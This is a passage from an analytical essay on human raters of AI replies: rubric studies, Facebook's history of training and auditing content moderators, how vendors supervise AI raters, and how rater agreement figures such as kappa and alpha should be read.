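| What the raters recorded | Agreement on labels (alpha) | Agreement on guidelines (alpha) | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.54 and 0.62 | Not recorded | About 60 minutes |
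| Guidelines | 0.46 and 0.58 | 0.29 and 0.39 | About 150 minutes |

The second pair disagreed about which guideline applied in 115 cases, but in 66 of these they chose the same label, so labels alone would have hidden the disagreement. The pair who recorded only labels said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may simply have learned the guidelines by then, but their labels can't show whether they had.

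Ruggeri and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that their method ensures adherence "by definition" because raters have only the guidelines to go on. A rater could still decide that a sentence sounds opinionated and then look for a guideline to match, and anyone who reads 12 guidelines about subjectivity can probably guess the hidden labels. The figures are also rough, because only two people used each method.

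The method would need changes for preference labels, where several guidelines often apply at once. One rater might cite a rule about honesty in favour of the alarming reply because the illnesses are possible, while another might cite the same rule against it because a brain tumour is so unlikely. Raters would have to record why one guideline outweighed another, as Razeghi suggests, and also how they interpreted each one.

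### Rubrics written by experts

Rubrics have become common in testing and training since 2025. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts in finance and law wrote criteria for each prompt and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. Other experts who reviewed the finished rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that the individual criteria were reasonable, but a second expert writing a rubric from scratch might have chosen different criteria or weights.

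Weights are a particular weakness of rubrics. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's view of which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to have the larger weights. The panel was a language model playing five experts, so the result doesn't prove that the human experts were wrong, but it suggests that competent judges can disagree about weights. A rater who only ticks boxes can't correct the weights.

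Raters also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI replies to health questions met criteria from a fixed list of 34. Most cases were judged by two physicians each, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. The choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so a few badly worded criteria could not account for it. Consistent differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, which also rules out a few unusually strict physicians as the cause.

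Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous and 13.2% when it was clear. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with disagreement at 13.4%. The tired user's single sentence leaves out nearly everything a doctor would want to know, so raters would probably disagree about it even with a rubric. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

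Raters may also have to decide whether a criterion applies at all. In tests for *RAR^2* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, experts judged that 12.6% to 14.6% of the criteria they checked did not apply to the answer.

Other studies found that rubrics leave graders much less to decide. Two writing tutors who scored essays for *iRULER* (2026) had an alpha of 0.96 on the total score and at least 0.80 on every criterion. But they worked at the same tutoring centre and had years of experience with rubrics, so shared habits may explain part of their agreement. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that "the rubric carries the judgment", because small AI models can grade well when they have one. Reliability was just as high when the graders had only the official answer (0.89) as when they had the full rubric (0.88). This suggests that graders can be interchangeable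 when a question has a known answer, which the tired user's message does not.

### Where the discretion goes

Finer formats take some discretion away from raters, which makes them more of an instrument. A rater who makes an overall choice may have discretion in Dworkin's strong sense, because the developer has no standard for how much fright an honest warning justifies. Deciding whether a reply "names no serious illness without good reason" still takes judgment, but the rater is applying somebody else's standard and can get it wrong.

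The strong discretion passes to whoever writes the criteria and sets the weights. If the developer's own staff do this, they settle a question they might have left to raters. If the developer hires outside experts, the case for treating raters as constituents applies at least as well to those experts, because they decide what every later rater will look for.

Those experts may have guidelines of their own. The six who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) received a handbook that required each criterion to be a single, independently verifiable assertion with an explicit condition for passing. This favours qualities that are easy to check. An expert can easily write such a criterion about advising the user to see a doctor, but would find it much harder to write one about frightening the user no more than necessary, and may leave it out.

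A developer can also let raters weigh the criteria themselves. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared a fixed weighted sum of criteria with a method in which an AI judge considered all the criteria and gave one overall score. The overall score led to better models, while the fixed sum gave the developer more control but could be brittle. Alternatively, the developer could keep the formula and choose the weights that best reproduce raters' overall choices on a sample of answers. The formula would then reflect the raters' trade-off between accuracy and reassurance, and the developer could apply it to answers the raters had never compared.

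## Training and supervising raters: the record of content moderation

Whatever format a developer chooses, it has to get raters to apply its standards instead of their own. Social media companies have faced this problem for about twenty years, with far more workers. They pay content moderators to decide whether posts, mostly ones that users have reported, break the company's rules. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators by early 2019 and wanted all of them to reach the same verdict on the same post, so moderation is the longest large-scale trial of the instrument view.

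### From one page to more than eighty

Facebook's original standard on hate speech, quoted in a Cato Institute guide for policymakers, banned "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable" content. Beyond that, early moderators had only about a page of internal guidance, which listed things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts at the time, remembered its main principle as "Feel bad? Take it down". At YouTube in 2006, a team of ten worked from one page of bullet points.

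Facebook could just about manage without detailed rules while most of its moderators were recent graduates in California, much like its users. In 2009 the company opened an office in Dublin and began to outsource moderation, and in 2010 it added a site in Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who wrote most of the first long rulebook in 2009, thought that even forty college students would disagree about what to delete if told to delete racist speech. His draft ran to about 15,000 words and tried to replace value judgments with features a moderator could see. He said a company can tell people to delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes. For threats of violence, Facebook's policy team listed four details: time, place, method and target. Moderators had to remove a post that specified any three of them.

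The rulebook later grew to more than 80 pages. Outsiders saw a version in 2012, when a moderator leaked an outsourcing firm's copy, and another in 2017, when the *Guardian* published training documents. Facebook itself published detailed standards in April 2018, though moderators still worked from a longer internal version.

Moderators fell back on their own views wherever the rules left room for them. In about 2010, Facebook gave new moderators in India a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, ending with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Jud Hoffman, who ran the policy team, recalled that wrong decisions spiked within a day or two because moderators were removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. The episode partly supports both views of the rater. One vague line let local taste decide what people could post, but the company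 noticed almost at once and treated the result as a mistake.

Facebook relied on training to prevent such mistakes. Sasha Rosse, who helped train the Hyderabad team, wanted rules clear enough to teach the job to someone who had never left a village in the Amazon. Some evidence suggests that professional training can override personal views. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) gave people legal problems that contained politically charged but irrelevant details. Judges largely agreed on the answers, while law students and members of the public tended to divide along political lines. But Facebook's moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, had about four weeks of training, far less preparation than judges, who have years of practice.

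### Audits and the correct answer

The fullest account of how Facebook checked moderators' work comes from that site, which the outsourcing company Cognizant ran. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees. Moderators judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. They had to decide whether a post broke the rules and, if so, which one. Choosing the wrong rule counted as an error even if the moderator was right that the post broke the rules.

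Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions for audit. A second Cognizant employee, who earned a dollar an hour more, reviewed them, and Facebook staff then checked some of those reviews. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, which the site had never reached for long, and accuracy was about 92% when Newton wrote. Moderators at another Cognizant site, in Tampa, regularly missed a target of 98%, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's summary of a later investigation by Newton.

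Facebook measured a moderator's accuracy by agreement with the auditor. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both let through an obvious heroin sale, Facebook would score the decision as correct. The small samples also made individual scores erratic. Suppose a moderator would agree with the auditors on 97% of all posts. If Facebook audits 55 decisions a week, three disagreements bring the score below 95%, which would happen by chance in about 23% of weeks.

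Falling short could cost moderators their jobs, so they had good reason to contest every error. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back". Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a more senior colleague to approve each one first. A former auditor told Newton that moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up unless he changed a ruling. If auditors sometimes gave in to such pressure, moderators helped decide which answers counted as correct.

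An audit with penalties gives a sensible moderator a reason to predict the auditor's decision instead of applying the rules. Suppose a moderator is 80% sure that the rules allow a post but thinks there is a 60% chance that the auditor would remove it. The moderator would leave the post up to follow the rules, but take it down to protect their score. Facebook cannot tell from the recorded decision whether it reflects the moderator's reading of the rules or a guess about the auditor.

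In Phoenix, the auditor was another contractor, and Facebook checked only a subset of the audits. A moderator could therefore get an excellent score by learning one colleague's habits. Even if moderators should guess what the company wants when a rule is unclear, as a defender of the instrument view could argue, their scores might not show whether they guessed correctly.

Moderators sometimes had trouble finding Facebook's current rule. They had to follow the public standards, the longer internal guidelines (including about 15,000 words of commentary on difficult questions), conclusions they had reached among themselves, and near-daily announcements on Facebook's internal social network. That network did not show posts in chronological order, and six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post appeared at the top. After the 2017 mass shooting in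 Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. A moderator who saw only the first message would have removed the video in error without misreading a rule or using any discretion.

At 92% accuracy, the 8% of decisions counted as errors weren't all cases of moderators using their own judgment. Some moderators misread clear rules, some followed old rulings, and some probably chose one reasonable reading while the auditor chose another. Moderators also recorded which rule they had applied, which gave Facebook some of the information it needed to separate these causes. In Newton's account, Facebook used that information to deduct more points.

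Newton's sources were a small group from one site, and a Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. But a moderator whom Cognizant offered for an interview also said, with his boss sitting beside him, that difficult decisions regularly stumped him.

### Whether moderators make policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky made the classic argument that people who apply rules also make them. He wrote that teachers, police officers and welfare workers develop routines to cope with vague or conflicting goals, too many cases, and supervisors who see little of what they do. A police officer who cannot stop every speeding driver, for example, has to decide which ones to stop. Lipsky thought these routines are in effect the policy for the public, whatever the legislature intended.

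During breaking news, content moderators in Phoenix tried to agree among themselves on whether a graphic image should come down, and their answer stood until managers walked the floor to correct it. Moderators could ask for help, but that took time, and managers wanted an explanation if a moderator's daily total of reviewed posts fell into the 200s. A moderator who was unsure about a post therefore had a reason to pick the usual answer and move on. If hundreds of moderators do this, the usual answer becomes, in effect, a rule for users, even though nobody wrote it into the policy.

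Escalation, the practice of sending a hard case to someone more senior, should have prevented this. In Facebook's early system, when two moderators disagreed, a supervisor or specialist made the decision, and lawyers or policy staff at headquarters could take the hardest cases. A supervisor who left in 2012 remembered simply passing doubtful cases up. By 2019 there was a vendor between the moderators and Facebook. Every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged questions to Facebook, apparently because they feared annoying the client.

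The vendor then filled gaps in Facebook's rules itself. The rules did not explicitly ban images of erotic choking, and three former moderators said that a team leader had declared them acceptable unless the fingers pressed into the skin. As Lipsky described, policy was made in the course of applying it, but the team leader made it, and the moderators under them had no more say than if Facebook had written the rule.

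Lipsky's theory fits less well on supervision. Nobody records most of what a police officer or teacher does, whereas Facebook could inspect any decision a moderator made. It audited at most 4% of these decisions, but moderators did not know which ones, so they had to treat every decision as one that might be audited.

Sarah Roberts (2019), who interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen*, describes one at a large Silicon Valley company who objected to its policy of not treating blackface as hate speech by default. He argued against the policy repeatedly in weekly meetings with the policy staff, an opportunity many raters lack. The staff listened but never changed the rule.

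Users have had more success. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Tarleton Gillespie follows Facebook's long dispute with mothers whose breastfeeding photographs it had removed. The mothers organised protests, journalists took up the story, and Facebook eventually relaxed its rule. In 2007, YouTube took down a video of Egyptian police brutality. It restored the video after journalists and protesters explained that a human rights activist had posted it, and then added another exception to its ban on violence. In both cases, the front-line decision led to a rule change mainly because outsiders could see it and complain.

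YouTube's first moderators helped write its rules. In 2006, the team of ten contributed to a six-page booklet that replaced the bullet points they had been using. They worked for the company and could talk to its lawyers and policy staff. After platforms outsourced the work, the people who discovered gaps in the rules seldom met the people who could fill them. When rules leave cases open, as Hart argued all rules must, front-line workers can decide those cases themselves. But whether their decisions last seems to depend much more on who they can talk to than on how much the rules leave open.

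### Meta's figures since 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, announced looser rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and began relying on user reports instead of automated searches to find less serious violations. The new rules let users call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation, so posts that moderators had to remove in December were acceptable in January. Moderators who disagreed still had to apply the new rules, which makes this an unusually clear case of workers carrying out someone else's judgment.

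Meta justified the change partly by estimating that one or two out of every ten removals had been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later stated that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis. Part of that drop may have come from removing fewer posts, which usually reduces the number of mistaken removals even if the company's judgment is no better.

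The company then began to publish its worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. The first figures appeared in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the latest in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| When | What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Moderators' agreement with auditors in Phoenix | About 92%, against a target of 95% | Newton |
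| 2019 | Moderators' accuracy in Tampa | Regularly below a target of 98% | Creative Loafing Tampa Bay |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Correct removals as a share of all removals | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | Meta |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Correct removals as a share of all removals | About 91% on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | Meta |

The figures from 2019 and those since 2025 are not comparable. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts and remove 100, ten of them by mistake. If every other decision is right, precision is 90% but accuracy is 99%. Precision also covers removals by automated systems, and it does not count violations that nobody caught.

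Both measures require someone to decide what the correct answer was. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people relabel a sample of removed posts. Since they sometimes make mistakes too, two of them may review the same post, with a third to break ties. This procedure is sensible, but the correct answer is still a verdict by people applying the same rules, so any misreading they all share will not appear in the error rate.

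Meta has also published evidence of how much training affects reviewers' labels. In late 2025, its estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered the labels they gave to samples. Meta reported a similar effect the quarter before. Nobody could have predicted these changes in labelling from the written rules alone. Agreement among Baes and colleagues' raters may have fallen for a similar reason when a newcomer joined.

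AI models are taking over much of this work. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would rely less on outside vendors and keep people for the most critical decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have already replaced half of human review requests. Meta wants them to handle nine out of ten tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

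*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* in interviews that Meta's moderation systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams have only half their former staff. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The 13% figure is an average, so the systems could still do worse on difficult posts, as the employees complained. It also depends on whose answers Meta counted as correct.

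### How vendors supervise AI raters

AI developers supervise raters in much the same way. New raters usually read the guidelines, practise on example tasks and take a test, as DeepMind's raters did for Sparrow. Once work begins, they can raise edge cases in a chat room. In calibration sessions, they label the same items and compare their answers with one another's or with a reference answer. If they still disagree, the client, usually the developer, can rule on the item, and the ruling becomes part of the guidelines.

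At OpenAI in 2022, contractors could ask the researchers questions directly. A rater who works for a vendor may have to go through a team leader and a project manager to reach the developer. As in Phoenix, both intermediaries have a reason not to bother the client and may be tempted to improvise an answer. If they do, the developer could receive consistent labels based on a rule it has never seen.

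For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, where people labelled images for machine learning. They found that the work mainly reflected the interests and priorities of people above the annotators, although other researchers had often blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. Clients chose the categories, managers and reviewers passed them down, and most people involved treated them as a technical matter rather than someone's choice.

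Miceli and Julian Posada reached a similar conclusion in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from work on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. They argue that the instructions reflected the client's view of the world, and that workers who badly needed the income had strong reasons to comply.

This fieldwork is good evidence about who has authority, and there it favours the instrument view. It is weaker evidence that the client's instructions settle each case. Even a worker who wants only to please the client has to guess when the categories don't fit, and has good reason to present the guess as what the client wanted. Guessing is probably harder for preference labels than for image labels. Someone told to draw a box around each car may be unsure whether to include a van, but someone comparing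 the replies given to the tired user will be unsure about almost every part of the comparison.

Raters do not always know how reviewers will score them. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, in which US data workers describe their jobs, includes unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among its themes. A rater who doesn't know the standard can only infer it from past corrections, which makes guessing about the reviewer almost unavoidable.

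Raters may also know more than the people who check them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce behind ChatGPT and Gemini now includes laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Suppose a rater who is a doctor compares the alarming reply to the tired user with the soothing one. The doctor prefers the alarming reply because diabetes is a real possibility, but expects a reviewer without medical training to choose the soothing one. A penalty for disagreeing with the reviewer would push the doctor towards the worse label, and the developer would lose the knowledge it hired the doctor to provide.

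Some raters may let AI make their judgments for them. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a *404 Media* report that people training OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI. An audit for agreement could easily miss this, because an AI model's typical choice may well match the expected answer.

### What raters' instructions contain

Reporters have obtained instructions that developers or their vendors gave to raters. In December 2024, Charles Rollet reported for *TechCrunch* on contractors at GlobalLogic, a vendor that rates Gemini's answers for Google. The contractors could previously skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under a new instruction, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Google responded that these ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help measure how well its systems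 work.

A rater without medical training might follow this instruction on a technical question about heart disease by judging the answer's tone and layout and ignoring its medical content. The label would then comply with the guidelines but be a poor measure of the answer's quality, because guidelines can't make a rater an instrument for judgments the rater is unable to make.

Varsha Bansal interviewed Gemini raters for the *Guardian* in September 2025. One said the model had been forbidden to use racial slurs until a rule introduced in February allowed it to repeat a slur the user had typed. Another said the time allowed for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Raters who gave different scores to the same answer had to meet and agree on one, and a worker complained that the more domineering person tended to win. In such cases, the developer would see agreement that the guidelines had not produced.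 These are a few workers' accounts, but they match what moderators said about changing rules and time pressure.

Grace Kay reported for *Business Insider* in February 2025 that xAI told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. The company had clearly chosen a political direction for the model, but the instruction would still leave tutors a good deal to decide, because two of them could disagree about whether a given answer about immigration counts as woke.

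Meta's instructions were much more detailed. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of *Reuters* described an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. One passage allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, and removed the passage after *Reuters* asked about it.

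A contractor who marked such a conversation as unacceptable would have departed from the guidelines, and an audit would have counted this as an error. Audits enforce whatever the guidelines contain, including passages that the company disowns once the public hears of them. A developer that treats every departure as the rater's mistake loses one of its few ways to find errors in its guidelines.

### Appeals and what a label affects

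Moderators and AI raters differ most in what happens after they decide. A moderator's decision applies to a particular post, and its author can usually find out and object. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, nearly all users now receive notice when Meta restricts their content for violating local law. Users who lose an appeal to Meta can ask the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created, to review the decision. The Board takes up few cases, but it also recommends changes to the rules. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80% of them.

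One weakness of the system is that "exploring" a recommendation may not lead to any change. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of the same *Guardian* report, also reports employees' concern that users have few ways to appeal automated removals, although Meta says users can appeal. Even so, appeals and protests have led to corrections of moderators' decisions and sometimes of the rules.

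Nothing comparable exists for preference labels. The tired user will never learn that a rater once preferred one kind of reply to another, and would have no one to complain to. The rater may be able to contest a bad score, as moderators did in Phoenix, but that appeal concerns the rater's pay or job, and the people whom the label will affect have no say in it.

A label also has a wider but more diluted effect than a moderator's decision. Google has used raters' judgments in its search engine for years. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes about 16,000 contract raters who score search results. No single score moves a page up or down, but Google uses the scores together to test and train its rankings. Similarly, one unusual ranking of the replies to the tired user would probably make little difference to a reward model, but a mild preference for reassurance over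 accuracy could affect its scores for many kinds of request if most raters shared it.

Content moderation is becoming more like AI rating. heise reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers made in appeals. A reviewer's decision on one post may therefore also affect how a model treats similar posts in future. Users can still appeal each removal, but a successful appeal restores only that post and doesn't change the model unless Meta retrains it on the result.

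Supervision borrowed from moderation is therefore poorly suited to AI raters. An audit that compares each rater with an expected answer is good at finding the lone dissenter, whose labels have little effect on the model, but it tends to miss a preference that most raters share, particularly if the auditors share it too. Reward models learn these shared preferences best. To find them, a developer would need to compare its raters as a group with people outside the programme, such as its own policy staff, doctors or patients.

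## Reading agreement figures

The same level of agreement between raters can arise in several ways, some of which involve neither following instructions nor exercising judgment. Researchers nevertheless often treat agreement as a measure of how well guidelines work, which assumes that high agreement means raters carried out the developer's instructions and low agreement means they followed their own views.

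### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers and choose the same answer in 73 of them. Their raw agreement is 73%, but they would have agreed on some pairs without reading a word. If each rater picks the left-hand answer half the time, they will agree by chance on about 50 pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula, which here works out as

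$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.73-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.46$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The raters have covered 46% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}=1-\frac{0.27}{0.50}=0.46$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. In a simple case like this, alpha and kappa are practically identical. Alpha can also handle larger groups, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

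Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In HealthBench, a test of AI replies to health questions, physicians decided that a reply met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time. That is higher than the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors, but the physicians' kappa is lower, at about 0.38 compared with 0.45. James warns against fixed thresholds for good agreement because the same kappa can mean different things in different tasks.

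### Three ways to reach 73%

The two raters may have been aiming at one correct answer for every pair, fixed by the guidelines, and sometimes missing it. If each finds it independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.84$$

This is the instrument view with some slips. But the guidelines might instead settle only a share $s$ of the pairs, which the raters always get right, and leave them to toss a coin for the rest:

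$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=0.46$$

On this account, the guidelines decide fewer than half of the pairs, and the remaining labels reflect nobody's judgment. But kappa would also be 0.46 if neither rater ever slipped or guessed and their tastes simply differed on 27 of the 100 pairs. Each rater would then give the same labels next month, which would fit the constituent view.

A result from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) helps to choose between these accounts. In this OpenAI project, which preceded InstructGPT, labelers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with one another 72% of the time. On pairs that several labelers had judged, a single label matched the researchers' choice in 72% of cases, and the majority of three labels matched it in 77%.

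If labelers and researchers each independently found the correct answer about 83% of the time, the labelers' majority vote should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from coin tosses, voting would have left the figure at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the figure expected from independent mistakes. However, a taste most people share would have the same effect. If five people in six prefer the shorter summary, a vote will usually pick it, and so will most researchers, whether or not the guidelines mention length.

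### Figures from contractors and experts

One might expect experts to agree more often than contractors do, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Professionals compared unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupations, some produced by people and some by AI models, and usually spent over an hour on each comparison. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often psychiatrists and psychologists agreed on whether a reply about mental health was desirable.

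In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies on eight qualities. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters or error.

| Year | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Source |
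|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Choosing the better summary | Researchers with one another | 73% (±4) | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| 2020 | The same | Labelers with researchers | 77% (±2) | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| 2022 | Ranking answers to prompts | Contractors who labeled training data | 72.6% (±1.5) | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | The same | Held-out contractors, not screened | 77.3% (±1.3) | Ouyang and colleagues |
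| 2022 | Choosing between chatbot replies | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| 2025 | Comparing professional work | Experts in the occupation | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| 2025 | Checking health replies against criteria | Physicians | 55–75% | HealthBench, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas |
| 2025 | Judging mental health replies | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 71–77% | OpenAI |
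| 2026 | Scoring mental health replies | Three psychiatrists | ICC 0.087–0.295 | Jafari and colleagues |

The agreement percentages for experts are no higher than those for contractors, although the experts may have had harder cases. Counting methods also differ, even for the same dataset. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that its physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases.

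The InstructGPT figures provide no evidence that screening made contractors more uniform in their judgments. OpenAI screened the contractors who labeled its training data, partly for agreement with its researchers. It did not screen the held-out contractors, who labeled none of that data, yet they agreed with one another more often, by a gap larger than the margins of error. If the two groups judged different comparisons, the held-out group may have had easier ones.

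Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative. They also noticed that their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It seems likely that training averaged out some of the individual workers' noise. If the crowdworkers had disagreed with the researchers only because they shared a different set of values, the model should have learned those values.

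Some published figures are much higher because of how researchers prepared the data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890. They collected at least three labels for each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than two points. If five people chose labels by tossing coins, at least three labels would always match, and keeping only those three would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale the researchers used, but they acknowledge that this processing contributed to their result. An agreement figure calculated after filtering describes the data that the reward model receives, but is a poor measure of how much the raters agreed.

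### Whether the developer has one judgment

The instrument view assumes that the developer has a judgment for raters to carry out. But the researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, from about 80% on the easiest comparisons to about 65% on the hardest. Labelers matched the researchers at least as well as the researchers matched one another. They could hardly have done better, because even someone who copied one researcher perfectly would have matched a colleague's choice only about 73% of the time.

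Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, but we can't tell why from the figure alone. A defender of the instrument view can argue that OpenAI already had a standard, and that colleagues pointed out where individual researchers had misapplied it. The discussion may instead have created a new standard, or one researcher may have given way to another.

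A judgment that researchers reach by discussion covers only the pairs they discuss, and labelers judged most comparisons alone. A labeler who asked OpenAI staff about a hard pair might have received different answers from different people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* told labelers that there were no "hard and fast rules" for weighing one quality of a summary against another, and that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. If the feedback came from researchers who disagreed, different labelers could have learned different trade-offs.

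### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree about preferences, using the individual labels behind two public datasets. Four raters compared each pair of answers in MultiPref, while three to five raters scored each answer in HelpSteer2. Before any filtering, weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

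Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as divergent if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater reported a slight preference or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes.

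| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
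| Refusals | Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, which supports the constituent view.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and answers and did not test whether raters would stand by their choices. When one answer is 356 words and the other 53, length is an obvious explanation, but a rater may have chosen at random. Many pairs that raters agreed on may also have differed in length. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately on which causes applied, with a kappa of about 0.59 for each dataset.

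Even if the table is right, the causes of disagreement have different implications. A developer can settle many disputes about length by adding a line to the guidelines. If a prompt allows two readings, raters may be trying to work out what the user meant, which is closer to giving evidence than to expressing a taste. The safety disputes are the best examples of raters making decisions that matter. In one, about a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. A choice between those answers can teach a model what to treat as acceptable.

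### Whether there is a preference to record

Zhang and colleagues assume that any label that isn't a mistake expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this, drawing on sixty years of social science. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it, from whatever stands out at the time. For example, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear 10% die.

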